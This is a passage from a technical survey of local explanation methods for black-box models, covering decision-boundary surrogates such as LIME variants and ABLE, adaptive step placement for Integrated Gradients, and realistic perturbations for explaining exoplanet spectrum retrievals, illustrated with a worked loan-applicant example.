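Laugel and colleagues measure how well the surrogate matches the black box near the instance, which they call Local Fidelity. They draw test points evenly from a ball centered on the instance rather than the boundary point, and score the surrogate by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random point of one class above a random point of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They express the ball's radius as a share of the largest distance between the instance and any record in the dataset.

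The black-box models were random forests. LIME-K is LIME with a narrower kernel whose width was tuned for each dataset. The boundary method used a training radius of 0.3, and the test radius was 0.05 (for half-moons, the text gives 0.2 instead).

| Dataset | LIME | LIME-K | Boundary method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
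| News popularity | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

The paper reports gains of 0.08 to 0.18 over both versions of LIME, but that range holds only for the default version. The gains over LIME-K range from 0.01 to 0.15. So on half-moons, a narrower kernel achieves nearly as much as moving the samples, but it achieves little on the four real datasets.

This is good evidence that the method finds the direction of the boundary. The AUC of a linear surrogate depends only on that direction, not on how steep the surrogate is or where it places the boundary. With income as the only input, both lines in the loan table would have an AUC of 1. The AUC is also undefined when all the test points belong to one class, so it cannot be used to assess an instance whose test ball does not reach the boundary. Laugel and colleagues list too small a test radius among the problems they still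 want to address. The test therefore provides the least evidence about applicants far from the boundary, for whom the choice of centre matters most.

### US-LIME

*US-LIME* (Saadatfar and Kiani Zadegan, 2024) selects samples close to both the decision boundary and the instance. It generates candidates and filters them in two steps. One step favours uncertain points, where the black box's class probability is near 0.5, and the other favours points near the instance. The method then fits a linear surrogate to the remaining points. The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) groups US-LIME with other methods that replace LIME's purely random sampling.

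Because the filter needs class probabilities, every candidate requires a query, even those it discards. Suppose we draw incomes evenly between $20,000 and $60,000 and keep those that score between 0.3 and 0.7. About one in ten remains, all between $37,900 and $42,100. If we then keep the half nearer the applicant, the fitted slope is about 1.9, so the explanation still essentially describes the boundary. Filtering by distance first would give a very different result, since incomes within $5,000 of the applicant's all score at most 0.12. Samples can be near both the instance and the boundary only if the instance is already near the boundary.

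Saadatfar and Kiani Zadegan report higher fidelity for US-LIME than for LIME, BayLIME and the boundary method of Laugel and colleagues, with little dependence on the kernel width. Later tests by other groups are less favourable. In repeated runs by Chugh and colleagues, US-LIME was less stable than LIME on all four tabular datasets and slightly more stable on both image datasets. On Adult, for example, its similarity score was 0.42, compared with 0.67 for LIME. US-LIME took 1.65 seconds to produce an explanation with 500 queries on COMPAS, about fifteen times as long as LIME.

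### Pairs on either side of the boundary

Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ABLE*, object that filtering can still leave too few points on one side of the boundary. Their method builds the points in pairs:

1. Create 150 noisy copies of the instance, at most 0.2 away in standardised units.
2. From each copy, run an adversarial attack, a search for a very small change that makes the black box return another class.
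3. From the resulting point, run a second attack back to the original class. The two end points now lie close together on opposite sides of the boundary.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the 300 end points and their classes.

One copy of our applicant might have an income of $31,000. The first attack could raise the income to $40,100, where the bank approves, and the second could lower it to $39,900, where the bank rejects.

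Khadka and colleagues tested four kinds of attack with three neural networks on each of six tabular datasets. They measured fidelity with R² and stability by slightly changing the instance and comparing the five most important features before and after. The comparison included GLIME and CALIME, which uses causal relationships estimated from a reference dataset to generate more realistic perturbations.

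| Method | Needs gradients | Average R² | Average stability | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABLE, PGD attack | yes | 0.906 | 0.915 | 1.37–3.78 |
| ABLE, DeepFool variant | yes | 0.898 | 0.928 | 0.42–1.43 |
| ABLE, FGSM attack | yes | 0.880 | 0.932 | 0.12–0.48 |
| ABLE, HopSkipJump attack | no | 0.831 | 0.901 | 2.12–4.14 |
| CALIME | no | 0.612 | 0.435 | 52.3–64.8 |
| US-LIME | no | 0.516 | 0.880 | 0.15–0.42 |
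| GLIME | no | 0.502 | 0.903 | 0.15–0.25 |
| LIME | no | 0.502 | 0.878 | 0.11–0.21 |

Three of the four attacks use gradients from inside the network, so only the HopSkipJump version works on a true black box. It takes about twenty times as long as LIME and is no more stable than GLIME. ABLE had the highest fidelity in 16 of 18 cases when the best of the four attacks was chosen for each case, but HopSkipJump alone beat every baseline in only 12. Khadka and colleagues point out that the FGSM version needs only 300 queries, but someone paying for queries to a vendor's model would not normally have the gradients it requires.

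The differences in R² are hard to interpret because Khadka and colleagues tested each baseline on points from its own neighbourhood. They tested ABLE on noisy copies of the instance, nearly all exactly 0.2 away, whereas LIME samples far more widely.

ABLE's scores are also surprisingly high. Its surrogate learns only from classes at the boundary, so its steepness is not directly tied to the black box's. If a logistic surrogate correctly placed the loan boundary at $40,000 but were twice as steep as the black box, its R² within $2,000 of the applicant on $30,000 would be −4.7. Finding the boundary is therefore not enough to produce an average near 0.9, unless many of the test instances were close to it. The stability results do not have this problem because the same test was used for every method, but the gains there are small.

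### Where an explanation should be centred

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, give a geometric reason for using the decision boundary to explain a classification. They argue that for a linear classifier, whose boundary is flat, only the direction perpendicular to the boundary is a faithful explanation. For a deep ReLU network, the gradient at the instance is perpendicular to the boundary that would exist if the instance's own linear piece continued forever, but the piece may end long before reaching that boundary. The $67,000 raise in the loan table is an error of this kind, because it assumes that the score keeps rising as slowly as it does at $30,000.

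They also prove that the gap between the gradients at the instance and at the nearest boundary point is at most λ times the distance between the two points, where λ limits how quickly the gradient can change. On the loan curve, λ is 6.16 and the distance is 0.5, so the gap can be at most 3.1, and it is actually 1.86. Because this limit shrinks with the distance, the choice of centre hardly matters for applicants close to the boundary.

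It also matters less for some networks than others. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the distance between the two gradients was 59.9 for an ordinary network and 1.23 for one trained to resist adversarial attacks. On ImageNet, one form of such training reduced the distance from 8.48 to 0.41. Part of the drop may only reflect smaller gradients. Still, most people have to explain ordinary networks, where the distance is larger.

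If the score depends only on a weighted sum of the inputs, the inputs rank in the same order around both centres, because the gradient changes in length but not in direction. The ranking can differ when inputs interact. Suppose the bank considers job tenure only for incomes above $35,000, and then treats each extra year as worth $1,000 of income. Around the applicant on $30,000, tenure has no effect. Around the boundary, one more year raises the score by about 0.1, as much as $1,000 does. The applicant should know both that staying in the job will not help at the current salary and that two more years would be enough after a raise to $38,000.

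*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) draws a related distinction between explaining a prediction and explaining the decision based on it. In one example, the score is A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃, all three features equal 1, and the system acts if the score is at least 1. Setting A₃ to 0 cuts the score from 22 to 2, so SHAP gives A₃ the largest weight. But changing A₃ alone to any value between 0 and 1 doesn't alter the decision, so the SHAP weights would mislead someone asking why the system acted.

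This supports looking at the boundary, but it is weaker support for fitting a surrogate there. Fernández-Loría and colleagues show that weights can mislead even when they describe the decision. For a decision that depends on two features, SHAP gives each a weight of 0.5 whether either change alone would reverse the decision or both are needed. In their simulated credit decisions on Lending Club loans, SHAP ranked the loan amount first for one rejected $28,000 application. A search found six sets of changes that would reverse that decision. One involved only the loan amount, and the other five all included income. For our applicant, "you need $10,000 more" is likewise more useful than a slope of 1.98, and Growing Spheres finds the $10,000 figure before any surrogate is fitted.

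The boundary surrogate also carries little information about the individual. Applicants on $20,000 and $39,000 have the same nearest boundary point when only income varies, so they get the same slope, although one needs a raise of $20,000 to reach it and the other $1,000. Shrestha and colleagues keep their samples in a ball around the instance because they hold that distant training points obscure the black box's behaviour there. That suits an auditor comparing nearly identical applicants, but it doesn't suit a rejected applicant who wants to be approved unless the ball reaches the boundary.

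Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, trace the dispute to the lack of an agreed meaning for "local". A customer refused credit may want a comparison with similar customers who were accepted, while a regulator may be looking for discrimination, and Poyiadzi and colleagues doubt that one method can serve both. They, including co-author Laugel, also acknowledge that the boundary method offers no clear way to set the radius and that one boundary point may not be enough when the boundary lies in several directions. RbX addresses the second problem by collecting boundary points on many sides.

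Wang and colleagues propose Boundary-based Integrated Gradient, which applies Integrated Gradients with the nearest boundary point as the reference input, so it averages the slopes along the whole line from the boundary to the instance. The method needs gradients from inside the network, but when income is the only input, the two-point slope between the applicant and the boundary gives the same average, 0.964 per $20,000.

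## Placing more points where the output rises fastest along a path

Methods that average the slopes along a line, such as the boundary-based version of Integrated Gradients, have to choose where on the line to measure them. The points are usually evenly spaced, but if the output is flat for most of the line and climbs over a short stretch, most of the points fall outside the climb. Several methods therefore put more points where the output rises fastest. How much this helps depends on what they compute from the measurements.

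### Adding up gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced Integrated Gradients to divide a prediction among the inputs. The reference input, or baseline b, stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. Along the straight line from b to the instance x0, input i earns the credit

(x0ᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x0 − b)) dα,

where α is the share of the path covered so far. In practice, it averages the gradients at m evenly spaced points. The exact credits add up to f(x0) − f(b), a property called completeness.

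Suppose the smooth loan model approves an applicant on $70,000, and the baseline is the same form with an income of $30,000. The score rises from 0.018 to 1.000, so income must get a credit of 0.982. Ten evenly spaced steps give a credit of 0.964, which is 1.8 per cent too low. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum of the credits within 5 per cent of the actual change in output, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They advise developers to compare the two figures and add steps if they differ.

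Integrated Gradients needs gradients from inside the model, so it is not strictly a black-box method. But it gives the cleanest comparison of even and uneven spacing, because the points can differ only in their position along a single line and we know in advance what the credits should add up to.

The same sum can also be estimated from queries alone. With forward differences, 50 points would take 1,050 queries for a form with twenty entries. GEEX, which Cai and Wunder (2024) describe in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, instead picks a random position on the path for every query, adds random noise to all inputs at once, and estimates the summed gradients from the outputs. This shares information between neighbouring positions, so the method does not have to divide its queries between adding points and making each gradient more accurate.

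Cai and Wunder deleted pixels in order of their credit and measured the average drop in confidence. On handwritten digits, with 5,000 queries per image, GEEX scored 0.947, slightly better than Integrated Gradients at 0.943. On ImageNet photographs, where the network takes about 268,000 input values, GEEX scored 0.795 and Integrated Gradients 0.881. LIME scored 0.693 with the same number of queries as GEEX. GEEX is a random design because it draws its positions on the path without regard to the outputs.

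### How Integrated Decision Gradients shares out its steps

Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, observe that an image classifier's logit, the raw score for a class before conversion to a probability, often climbs quickly early on the path from a black image and then levels off. They consider the gradients on the plateau uninformative, and there are so many of them that they can dominate the average.

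Their method, IDG, changes two things. It multiplies each gradient by the rate at which the output is rising at that point, so gradients on a plateau count for almost nothing. It also places its points unevenly:

1. Divide the path into N equal stretches and query the model at their ends.
2. Divide the output growth in each stretch by the growth over the whole path.
3. Multiply this share by M, the number of steps available, and round it. This is the number of steps for that stretch.
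4. Space the steps evenly within each stretch, compute the weighted gradients there, and allow for the different step widths when adding them up.

The loan path has ten stretches of $4,000, with 50 steps to divide among them. The six stretches from $30,000 to $54,000 get 3, 12, 19, 12, 3 and 1 steps, and the four beyond $54,000 get none. In Walker and colleagues' image example, 31 of the 50 samples fall in the first fifth of the path, where the logit rises from 0 to 7.2, compared with 10 under even spacing.

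They report, from a visual comparison on one image, that IDG with 50 adaptive steps produces attributions as strong as IDG with 600 evenly spaced ones. They also recommend setting N equal to M, so the 50 steps require another 50 queries for the first pass. Those queries need only outputs, which take less compute than gradients, and the total is still far below 600.

The broader results cover 5,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks. Insertion adds the highest-ranked pixels to a blurred image and measures how quickly the model's confidence rises, so higher scores are better. Deletion removes those pixels and measures how quickly confidence falls, so lower scores are better. On the network ResNet101, IDG scored 0.592 on insertion and 0.108 on deletion, compared with 0.498 and 0.181 for Integrated Gradients. IDG beat all four rival methods in all twelve comparisons.

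These scores combine the effects of the weighting and the placement. A smaller test on ResNet101 separates them:

| | Even steps | Adaptive steps |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, insertion | 0.513 | 0.532 |
| IDG, insertion | 0.546 | 0.586 |
| Integrated Gradients, deletion | 0.167 | 0.146 |
| IDG, deletion | 0.135 | 0.110 |

Walker and colleagues conclude that adaptive placement does not meaningfully improve Integrated Gradients, because it still scores below IDG with even steps. That conclusion is slightly too strong for the deletion score, where adaptive placement improved Integrated Gradients by 0.021 and IDG by 0.025. On insertion, Integrated Gradients gained about half as much as IDG. Still, the weighting clearly matters more than the placement for ordinary Integrated Gradients.

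The weighting also changes what the method measures. For the loan applicant, IDG converges to a credit of 2.66 for income, although the score rises by only 0.98. The loan curve is a counterexample to Walker and colleagues' claim that IDG keeps completeness when the output never falls along the path. Losing completeness does not affect the ranking of pixels, which is all that insertion and deletion test, but it would matter to an applicant who reads the credit as a share of the score.

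More recent work also gets large gains from weighting alone. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) compared methods on six networks, using 200 points. IDGI, which divides each output change along the path among the pixels in proportion to their squared gradients, beat Integrated Gradients on insertion and deletion tests for all six. Their method, ERIG, divides each change more evenly unless some gradients clearly stand out. It ranked pixels about as well as IDGI, and its explanations changed far less when the image changed slightly.

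### Steepness or curvature

To see why output growth is a poor guide for Integrated Gradients, we can work out where points do the most good. Suppose first that we replace a curve with flat pieces of width h. Within one piece, the squared gap between the curve and its average adds up to f′²h³/12. With ρ points per unit of length, h is 1/ρ, so the squared error per unit of length is

f′²/(12ρ²).

The density of points, ρ, is best when moving a point elsewhere would not reduce the error further. This happens when the derivative of the error with respect to ρ is the same everywhere, so f′²/ρ³ must be constant. Density should therefore be proportional to |f′|^(2/3), where |f′| is the steepness of the output along the path.

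If we join the points with straight lines instead, the error depends on the curvature f″ rather than the steepness. The squared gap over one piece is now f″²h⁵/120, and the error per unit of length is f″²/(120ρ⁴). By the same argument, density should be proportional to |f″|^(2/5). Berjón, Gallego and colleagues (2015) derive this rule in *Optimal Piecewise Linear Function Approximation for GPU-based Applications* by requiring every piece to contribute the same error. They also show that the best-fitting lines, which need not meet the curve at the points, have about one sixth of the squared error but the same optimal density.

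A steep straight line therefore needs only two points, while a staircase of flat pieces needs many. The rule for straight lines is accurate with many points, but it already works well with ten. The table shows three ways to space ten points along the loan path from $30,000 to $70,000, with a point at each end. The gaps are between the loan curve and the line that joins the points.

| Spacing | Points from $35,000 to $45,000 | Typical (root-mean-square) gap | Largest gap |
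|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 2 | 0.013 | 0.036 |
| Equal output change | 7 | 0.039 | 0.072 |
| By curvature | 4 | 0.004 | 0.009 |

Spacing by equal output change does worst. It puts seven points on the climb, including the almost straight middle part, and then fits a single line from $45,200 to $70,000, even though the curve bends sharply at the start of that range. At $51,200, the score is 0.989 and the line is at 0.917. Spacing by curvature puts points on both bends and leaves a gap of more than $3,000 across the steepest part of the curve.

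Simulations of combustion show a similar difference. *An Adaptive Moving Finite Element Method* (2019) describes a grid whose points move towards the parts of a flame that are hardest to approximate. The paper reports much better results when second derivatives controlled the grid than when the gradient did, because large errors also occurred outside the steepest region.

The same argument applies to Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients instead of drawing the output curve. An ordinary sum treats the gradient as constant from one point to the next, so its error depends on how fast the gradient changes, which is the curvature of the output. Where the output climbs in a straight line, the gradient is constant and one point is enough, yet placing points by output growth puts most of them on such stretches.

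Placing extra points where the output rises fastest gives Integrated Gradients some benefit, because an S-shaped climb has a bend at each end and the extra points land near both. IDG benefits more because the rate of rise is part of each term in its sum. A plateau adds almost nothing to that sum, so IDG doesn't need points there. For the loan path, 90 per cent of the sum comes from 35 per cent of the path with Integrated Gradients and from 23 per cent with IDG.

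Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse (2026), in *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*, point out that moving points along a fixed path leaves the exact integral unchanged, so it can improve only the numerical error. If the gradients on the plateau make an explanation noisy, measuring them more accurately will not remove the noise. Changing the exact integral requires changing the weights or the path. Niwarthana and colleagues change the path, routing it through genetic profiles that occur in their data.

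Even spacing can be more accurate than the alternatives when we need only a single total. For the loan gradients, the correct total is 0.982. If we add them up at the same ten points with the trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at the two ends of each piece, even spacing gives 0.978, curvature spacing 0.998 and equal output change 1.377. With even spacing, errors of opposite sign on the two sides of the climb largely cancel. Curvature spacing was best for drawing the curve, where errors above and below the curve don't cancel.

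### Uneven spacing for ordinary Integrated Gradients

Bhat and Raychowdhury (2023), in *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI*, wanted to produce the same explanations in less time. Their method also starts with a pass over equal stretches, but it then gives each stretch steps in proportion to the square root of its output change. When they used the output change itself, stretches with little change got hardly any steps.

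A short calculation supports the square root. In a stretch with n even steps, the error of an ordinary sum is roughly c/n, where c is proportional to the difference between the gradients at the two ends. For a fixed total number of steps, the combined error is smallest when n is proportional to √c. Strictly, c depends on the change in the gradient, whereas Bhat and Raychowdhury use the change in the output. For the loan path, with four stretches and twenty steps, this makes no difference after rounding:

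| Steps in proportion to | $30,000–40,000 | $40,000–50,000 | $50,000–60,000 | $60,000–70,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output change | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Square root of output change | 9 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Square root of change in gradient | 9 | 9 | 2 | 0 |

The tests used ImageNet images and the InceptionV3 network. For one image, the class probability reached 0.83 a quarter of the way along the path and 0.89 at the end. The tests counted the steps needed to bring the gap between the summed credits and the actual output change within a fixed tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.02, uneven spacing needed 2.7 times fewer steps than even spacing and ran 2.6 times faster. At 0.005, both figures were 3.6. The first pass took between 0.2 and 3.2 per cent of the running time.

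Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, base the placement directly on how fast the gradient changes. Their method, RiemannOpt, chooses the points that minimise

½ · Σ |g′(αⱼ)| · (αⱼ₊₁ − αⱼ)²,

where g is the gradient along the path. This is an approximate upper limit on the error of the sum. With many points, it implies a density proportional to the square root of |g′|. The method estimates |g′| from 200 images, averages it over all pixels, and then uses one set of points for every other image. The result is a fixed grid with uneven spacing, so a new image needs no first pass.

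Swain and Singhi tried it on about 40,000 ImageNet photographs, again with InceptionV3. The table gives the gap between the summed credits and the actual output change, as a share of that change. Blur IG replaces the straight path with one that gradually sharpens a blurred image.

| Points | Integrated Gradients, even | With RiemannOpt | Blur IG, even | With RiemannOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.708 | 0.404 | 0.886 | 0.269 |
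| 32 | 0.374 | 0.223 | 0.554 | 0.123 |
| 64 | 0.166 | 0.123 | 0.268 | 0.058 |
| 128 | 0.066 | 0.065 | 0.114 | 0.041 |

For Blur IG, 16 well-placed points do as well as 64 evenly spaced ones. For Integrated Gradients, the gain is closer to a factor of two at 16 points and disappears at 128, where the error first comes close to the recommended 5 per cent. The difference is probably due to where the gradient changes fastest. On the blurred path, this happens about 80 per cent of the way along, over a short final stretch where most of the sharpening occurs.

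The pattern for Integrated Gradients is the opposite of what Bhat and Raychowdhury found with the same network and dataset, where their method's advantage grew as the tolerance became stricter. The results may differ because Bhat and Raychowdhury adapt the spacing to each image, while RiemannOpt uses an average that may be slightly wrong for every image. Another possible reason is that Bhat and Raychowdhury fixed an absolute tolerance, whereas Swain and Singhi report relative errors. Neither experiment can establish which explanation is correct.

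A better summation rule can also remove much of the error. For the loan path, ten even steps with the gradient measured at the end of each step had an error of 0.018. Measuring it at the midpoint instead reduces the error to 0.002, with the same number of gradients and no first pass. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) notes that the midpoint rule converges faster for smooth models, and recommends explaining logits instead of probabilities because logits do not level off in the same way. For the loan model, the logit (the logarithm of the odds of approval) is exactly 8x, a straight line, so a single gradient anywhere on the path would be enough.

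For some networks, spacing hardly matters. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), the error in the total contribution was below 1 per cent of the output change with only a few evenly spaced steps and negligible with 64. However, the analysis excluded images whose computed contributions were all exactly zero, which removed 179 of 1,012 images at eight steps.

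### Random points on the path

Random placement is a poor choice for a smooth function on a line. If we draw ten incomes at random between $30,000 and $70,000 and average the loan model's gradients there, the typical error in the credit assigned to income is 0.41. We would need about 5,300 random draws to match the error of ten evenly spaced steps.

Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, make the same comparison for a method that appears to require random sampling. They average Integrated Gradients over many baselines along the path. They prove that this average equals a single sum along the original path, with the gradient at α weighted by G(α), the probability that a random baseline lies before α. With evenly distributed baselines, the weight is α.

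The sum therefore needs no random draws. With m baselines, the error of the random version falls as 1/√m, while the error of an evenly spaced sum with m points falls as 1/m for smooth models. Each random baseline also needs its own path of gradients. In a test on an S-shaped function of three inputs, the evenly spaced version's error was orders of magnitude smaller for the same number of gradients.

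Kamalov and colleagues also prove that the weights reduce the variance caused by noisy gradients to a third, if the noise is independent from point to point. But the weights shrink the credit too. If the gradient is constant along the path, the credit is halved, while the standard deviation of the noise falls only to 58 per cent. For our applicant, the credit for income drops from 0.98 to 0.25, since most of the climb comes early, where the weights are low. In both cases, the noise becomes larger relative to the credit.

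IDG is designed to emphasise the early climb, so the two methods can give opposite weight to the same gradients. Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients also has a different form of completeness, in which the credits add up to the output at the instance minus the average output along the path. A user who checks their sum against f(x0) − f(b) will wrongly think it is inaccurate.

Random sampling works better if it divides the path into stretches and draws points within each. *Monte Carlo integration of C^r functions with adaptive variance reduction* (2022) derives how many points to draw in each stretch. If the method uses only the first derivative of the function being averaged, this number grows with the square root of that derivative's size. Here the function is the gradient, so its derivative is again the curvature of the output.

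### What a coarse first pass can miss

If the first pass divides the path into too few stretches, it gives little information about where to place the later steps. Walker and colleagues varied the number of stretches, N, from 5 to 100 while keeping 50 steps for the second pass. Averaged over ten images, the deletion score was poor at N = 5 and improved sharply by N = 20. With five stretches, nearly all of an early rise in the output can fall within the first one. The method then spreads its steps evenly over that fifth of the path and cannot concentrate them where the output rises fastest within it.

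Bhat and Raychowdhury found that, with the total number of steps fixed, dividing the path into more than eight stretches reduced accuracy because some stretches received almost no steps. A minimum number of steps per stretch would be an obvious safeguard.

The first pass can also miss a change that reverses between two of its points. Suppose a flaw in the bank's model lowers the score by 0.3 at $55,000 but has no effect below $52,000 or above $58,000. A first pass with four stretches of $10,000 measures a rise of only 0.018 between $50,000 and $60,000. The square-root rule then gives this stretch two of the twenty steps, whereas an even grid would give it five. If the first pass does land in a dip, the formula for IDG gives the stretch where the output falls a negative number of steps, because it uses the signed change in output. Bhat and Raychowdhury avoid this by using the size of the change.

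With several inputs, a rule based on output growth can miss stretches where the inputs' effects cancel, even if the first pass records the output perfectly. Suppose income and debts both increase along the path, and over one stretch the extra income adds 0.2 to the score while the extra debts subtract 0.2. The output stays flat, so the rule puts no points there. Integrated Gradients should attribute 0.2 to income and −0.2 to debts for this stretch, but the estimate omits both contributions.

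The usual check would not reveal the mistake, because the missing credits cancel and the total is still right. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap in completeness equals the numerical error of the summed integral, but the proof does not cover the error for each input. Swain and Singhi acknowledge this limitation in their own measure, which they describe as a lower bound on the true error. Bhat and Raychowdhury base their reported step savings on the same kind of total.

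Checking each credit separately is safer. *Hypothesis Generation and Semantic Attribution in Inverse Perturbation Modeling* (2026) describes a procedure that compares the credits from 16 and 32 points and keeps doubling the number of points until the whole list changes by no more than about 0.1 per cent. The comparison adds up the size of every change, so positive and negative errors cannot cancel. Of four recorded cases, three stopped at 32 points and one at 64.

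The method can also add points after a first pass. *Neural Network Path Optimization for Finding Transition States* (2026) does this for paths between arrangements of atoms. It evaluates each step at nine points, computes the integral with a more accurate and a less accurate rule, and halves the step if the two results differ too much. For Integrated Gradients, the comparison could include the gradient of every input, so the stretch where income and debts cancel would get more points if either gradient varied there. The method would still miss a change narrow enough to fall between the points.

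Extra points can also go to particular paths, rather than to particular parts of a path. In *XU-RS* (2026), the final calculation used 512 points for each of 123 reference inputs and 2,048 for each of the other five, a total of 73,216 gradients. That is 28 per cent of the number needed if every path had 2,048 points. The total leaves out the earlier runs and checks, so the real saving was smaller.

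## Keeping perturbed inputs realistic: planetary spectra and noisy image gradients

A path from a black image to a photograph passes through dim copies of the photograph. The classifier may have seen few such images in training, so its gradients there may be a poor guide to how it handles ordinary photographs. The same problem affects every method that perturbs an input. Noise limits how short a step can be, and non-linearity limits how long. The step must also keep the input realistic, because the black box's response to an input too far from real data reveals little about its normal behaviour.

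Suppose the bank's form asks for both annual income and monthly pay. On every genuine form, the annual income is twelve times the monthly pay. Let x be the annual income, in the same units as before, and let y be the annual income implied by the monthly pay. The table compares three models that put different combinations of x and y into the loan curve, and gives their slopes for the applicant on $30,000.

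| Model uses | Slope, annual income alone | Slope, monthly pay alone | Slope, both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.141 | 0 | 0.141 |
| (x + y)/2 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.141 |
| 2x − y | 0.283 | −0.141 | 0.141 |

All three models agree on the score of every genuine applicant, so no amount of genuine training data could distinguish them. But a method that changes one entry at a time would give three different explanations, and for the third model it would report that higher monthly pay lowers the score. A shorter step doesn't help, because the step is in the wrong direction. Changing both entries together gives the same slope for all three models.

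The separate slopes are still correct, and an auditor would need them to see what happens when someone mistypes their monthly pay, but they don't describe how the model treats real applicants. Checking each entry's range separately, as the fmeffects software does, would not catch the problem.

### Explaining how a retrieval reads a planet's spectrum

Astronomers face an extreme version of this problem. When a planet passes in front of its star, its atmosphere blocks extra starlight at the wavelengths its gases absorb. The spectrum records how much light the planet blocks in each narrow wavelength bin. A program called a retrieval infers the amounts of water, carbon dioxide and other gases from the spectrum.

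Clarke, Yip and Nikolaou (2026), in *Gaussian perturbation interpretability for regression techniques to understand retrieval black-boxes*, explain such programs by perturbing the spectrum. Their main black box is TauREx-III, which simulates many candidate atmospheres and returns a probability distribution over those that fit the observation. They use the average of that distribution as the output. The physics of the simulation is known, but nobody has written down the mapping from a spectrum to the gases, so they treat TauREx-III as a black box. They can check their explanations against the known physics, which is rare in this field.

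They measure the step in units of instrument noise, the uncertainty of the telescope's measurement in each bin. This keeps every perturbed spectrum fairly close to what the telescope recorded. The steps lie on fixed grids, and the time per query largely determined how many points each grid could have:

| Black box and planet | Bins | Time per query | Steps, in units of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| TauREx-III, HD 209458 b | 18 | 36 minutes | 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±2 |
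| TauREx-III, HAT-P-26 b | 60 | 6.5 hours | 0, ±3 |
| Neural network, HAT-P-26 b | 60 | about 0.0005 seconds | 101 points from −3 to 3 |

The query at zero perturbation is the same for every bin, so explaining the first planet took 109 queries, or about 65 hours of computing. For the second planet, covering all 60 bins would have taken about 33 days even with the three-point grid, so Clarke and his co-authors perturbed only two regions of the spectrum. The 101-point grid needs 6,001 queries, which took the neural network less than three seconds on a laptop but would take TauREx-III about four and a half years.

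### Moving neighbouring wavelengths together

The obvious way to use these grids, changing one bin and leaving the rest alone, can create a spectrum that no atmosphere could produce, because gases absorb over bands wider than a bin. For example, a planet whose atmosphere is rich in carbon dioxide blocks more light at 4.2 and 4.4 micrometres as well as at 4.3.

Clarke and colleagues therefore add a smooth bump to the spectrum. If λ is a bin's wavelength, λ₀ is the wavelength at the centre of the bump, and s₀ is the noise in the central bin, the bin moves by

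k · s₀ · exp(−4 ln 2 · (λ − λ₀)²/w²),

where k is the step from the grid and w is the width of the bump at half its height. With w = 0.1 micrometres, a bin 0.05 micrometres from the centre moves half as far as the central bin, and one 0.1 micrometres away moves a sixteenth as far.

They chose the width by computing the correlation between every pair of wavelengths across a set of simulated atmospheres and plotting it against the distance between the two. A bell curve fitted to the result had a width of 0.101 micrometres, close to the 0.1 they had already settled on in preliminary tests. A wider bump would blur the explanation, and a narrower one would produce more impossible spectra. They warn that the same width may not suit other instruments or atmospheres.

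They compared bumps with single-bin changes on HD 209458 b, using 108 perturbed spectra for each. The best-fitting simulated atmosphere reproduced 76 per cent of a bump on average, but only 33 per cent of a single-bin change, because the retrieval mostly treated single-bin changes as noise.

The choice between bumps and single bins also matters for the step size. For water, they computed the slope of the response between each pair of neighbouring steps on the grid, such as 0.5 and 1, and compared the resulting maps across wavelengths. Maps from different pairs had an average correlation of 0.69 with bumps and 0.27 with single bins. An explanation based on single bins therefore depends heavily on which steps are chosen, and someone who can test only two or three steps cannot detect this.

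Part of this advantage comes from the size of the perturbation. A bump moves several bins at once, so it produces a larger response that is easier to distinguish from the randomness of the retrieval. At a step of one noise unit, the median response was 7.3 times the sampling error for bumps and 2.6 times for single bins. But size cannot explain why the retrieval followed a larger share of each bump, since that share already accounts for the size of the change.

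To check the explanations, Clarke and colleagues measured how strongly the light blocked in each bin varied with the amount of water across the plausible atmospheres produced by TauREx-III. The importance calculated with bumps had a correlation of 0.82 with this reference. When they used only one pair of neighbouring steps, the correlation ranged from 0.63 to 0.81 with bumps and from 0.32 to 0.76 with single bins. They do not treat the reference as a unique ground truth, because it describes correlations among plausible atmospheres rather than the response to a perturbation.

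No atmosphere could change just one bin of a spectrum, but random telescope errors commonly do, and a good retrieval should largely ignore them. Perturbing one bin therefore tests whether one bad reading could have changed the result. The bump is better for finding out which parts of the spectrum the retrieval relies on.

### What the bumps found and missed

Realistic perturbations can still give surprising explanations. For HAT-P-26 b, raising the spectrum around 4.29 micrometres, where carbon dioxide absorbs most strongly, lowered the retrieved amount of carbon dioxide by a factor of about 13. The planet already has so much carbon dioxide that adding more would make its atmosphere heavier and more compact, which would lower the peak of the band. TauREx-III instead fitted the higher peak with a lighter, warmer atmosphere that extended further from the planet. One could easily have mistaken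 this result for a fault in the explanation if the reference had not predicted the direction of the change.

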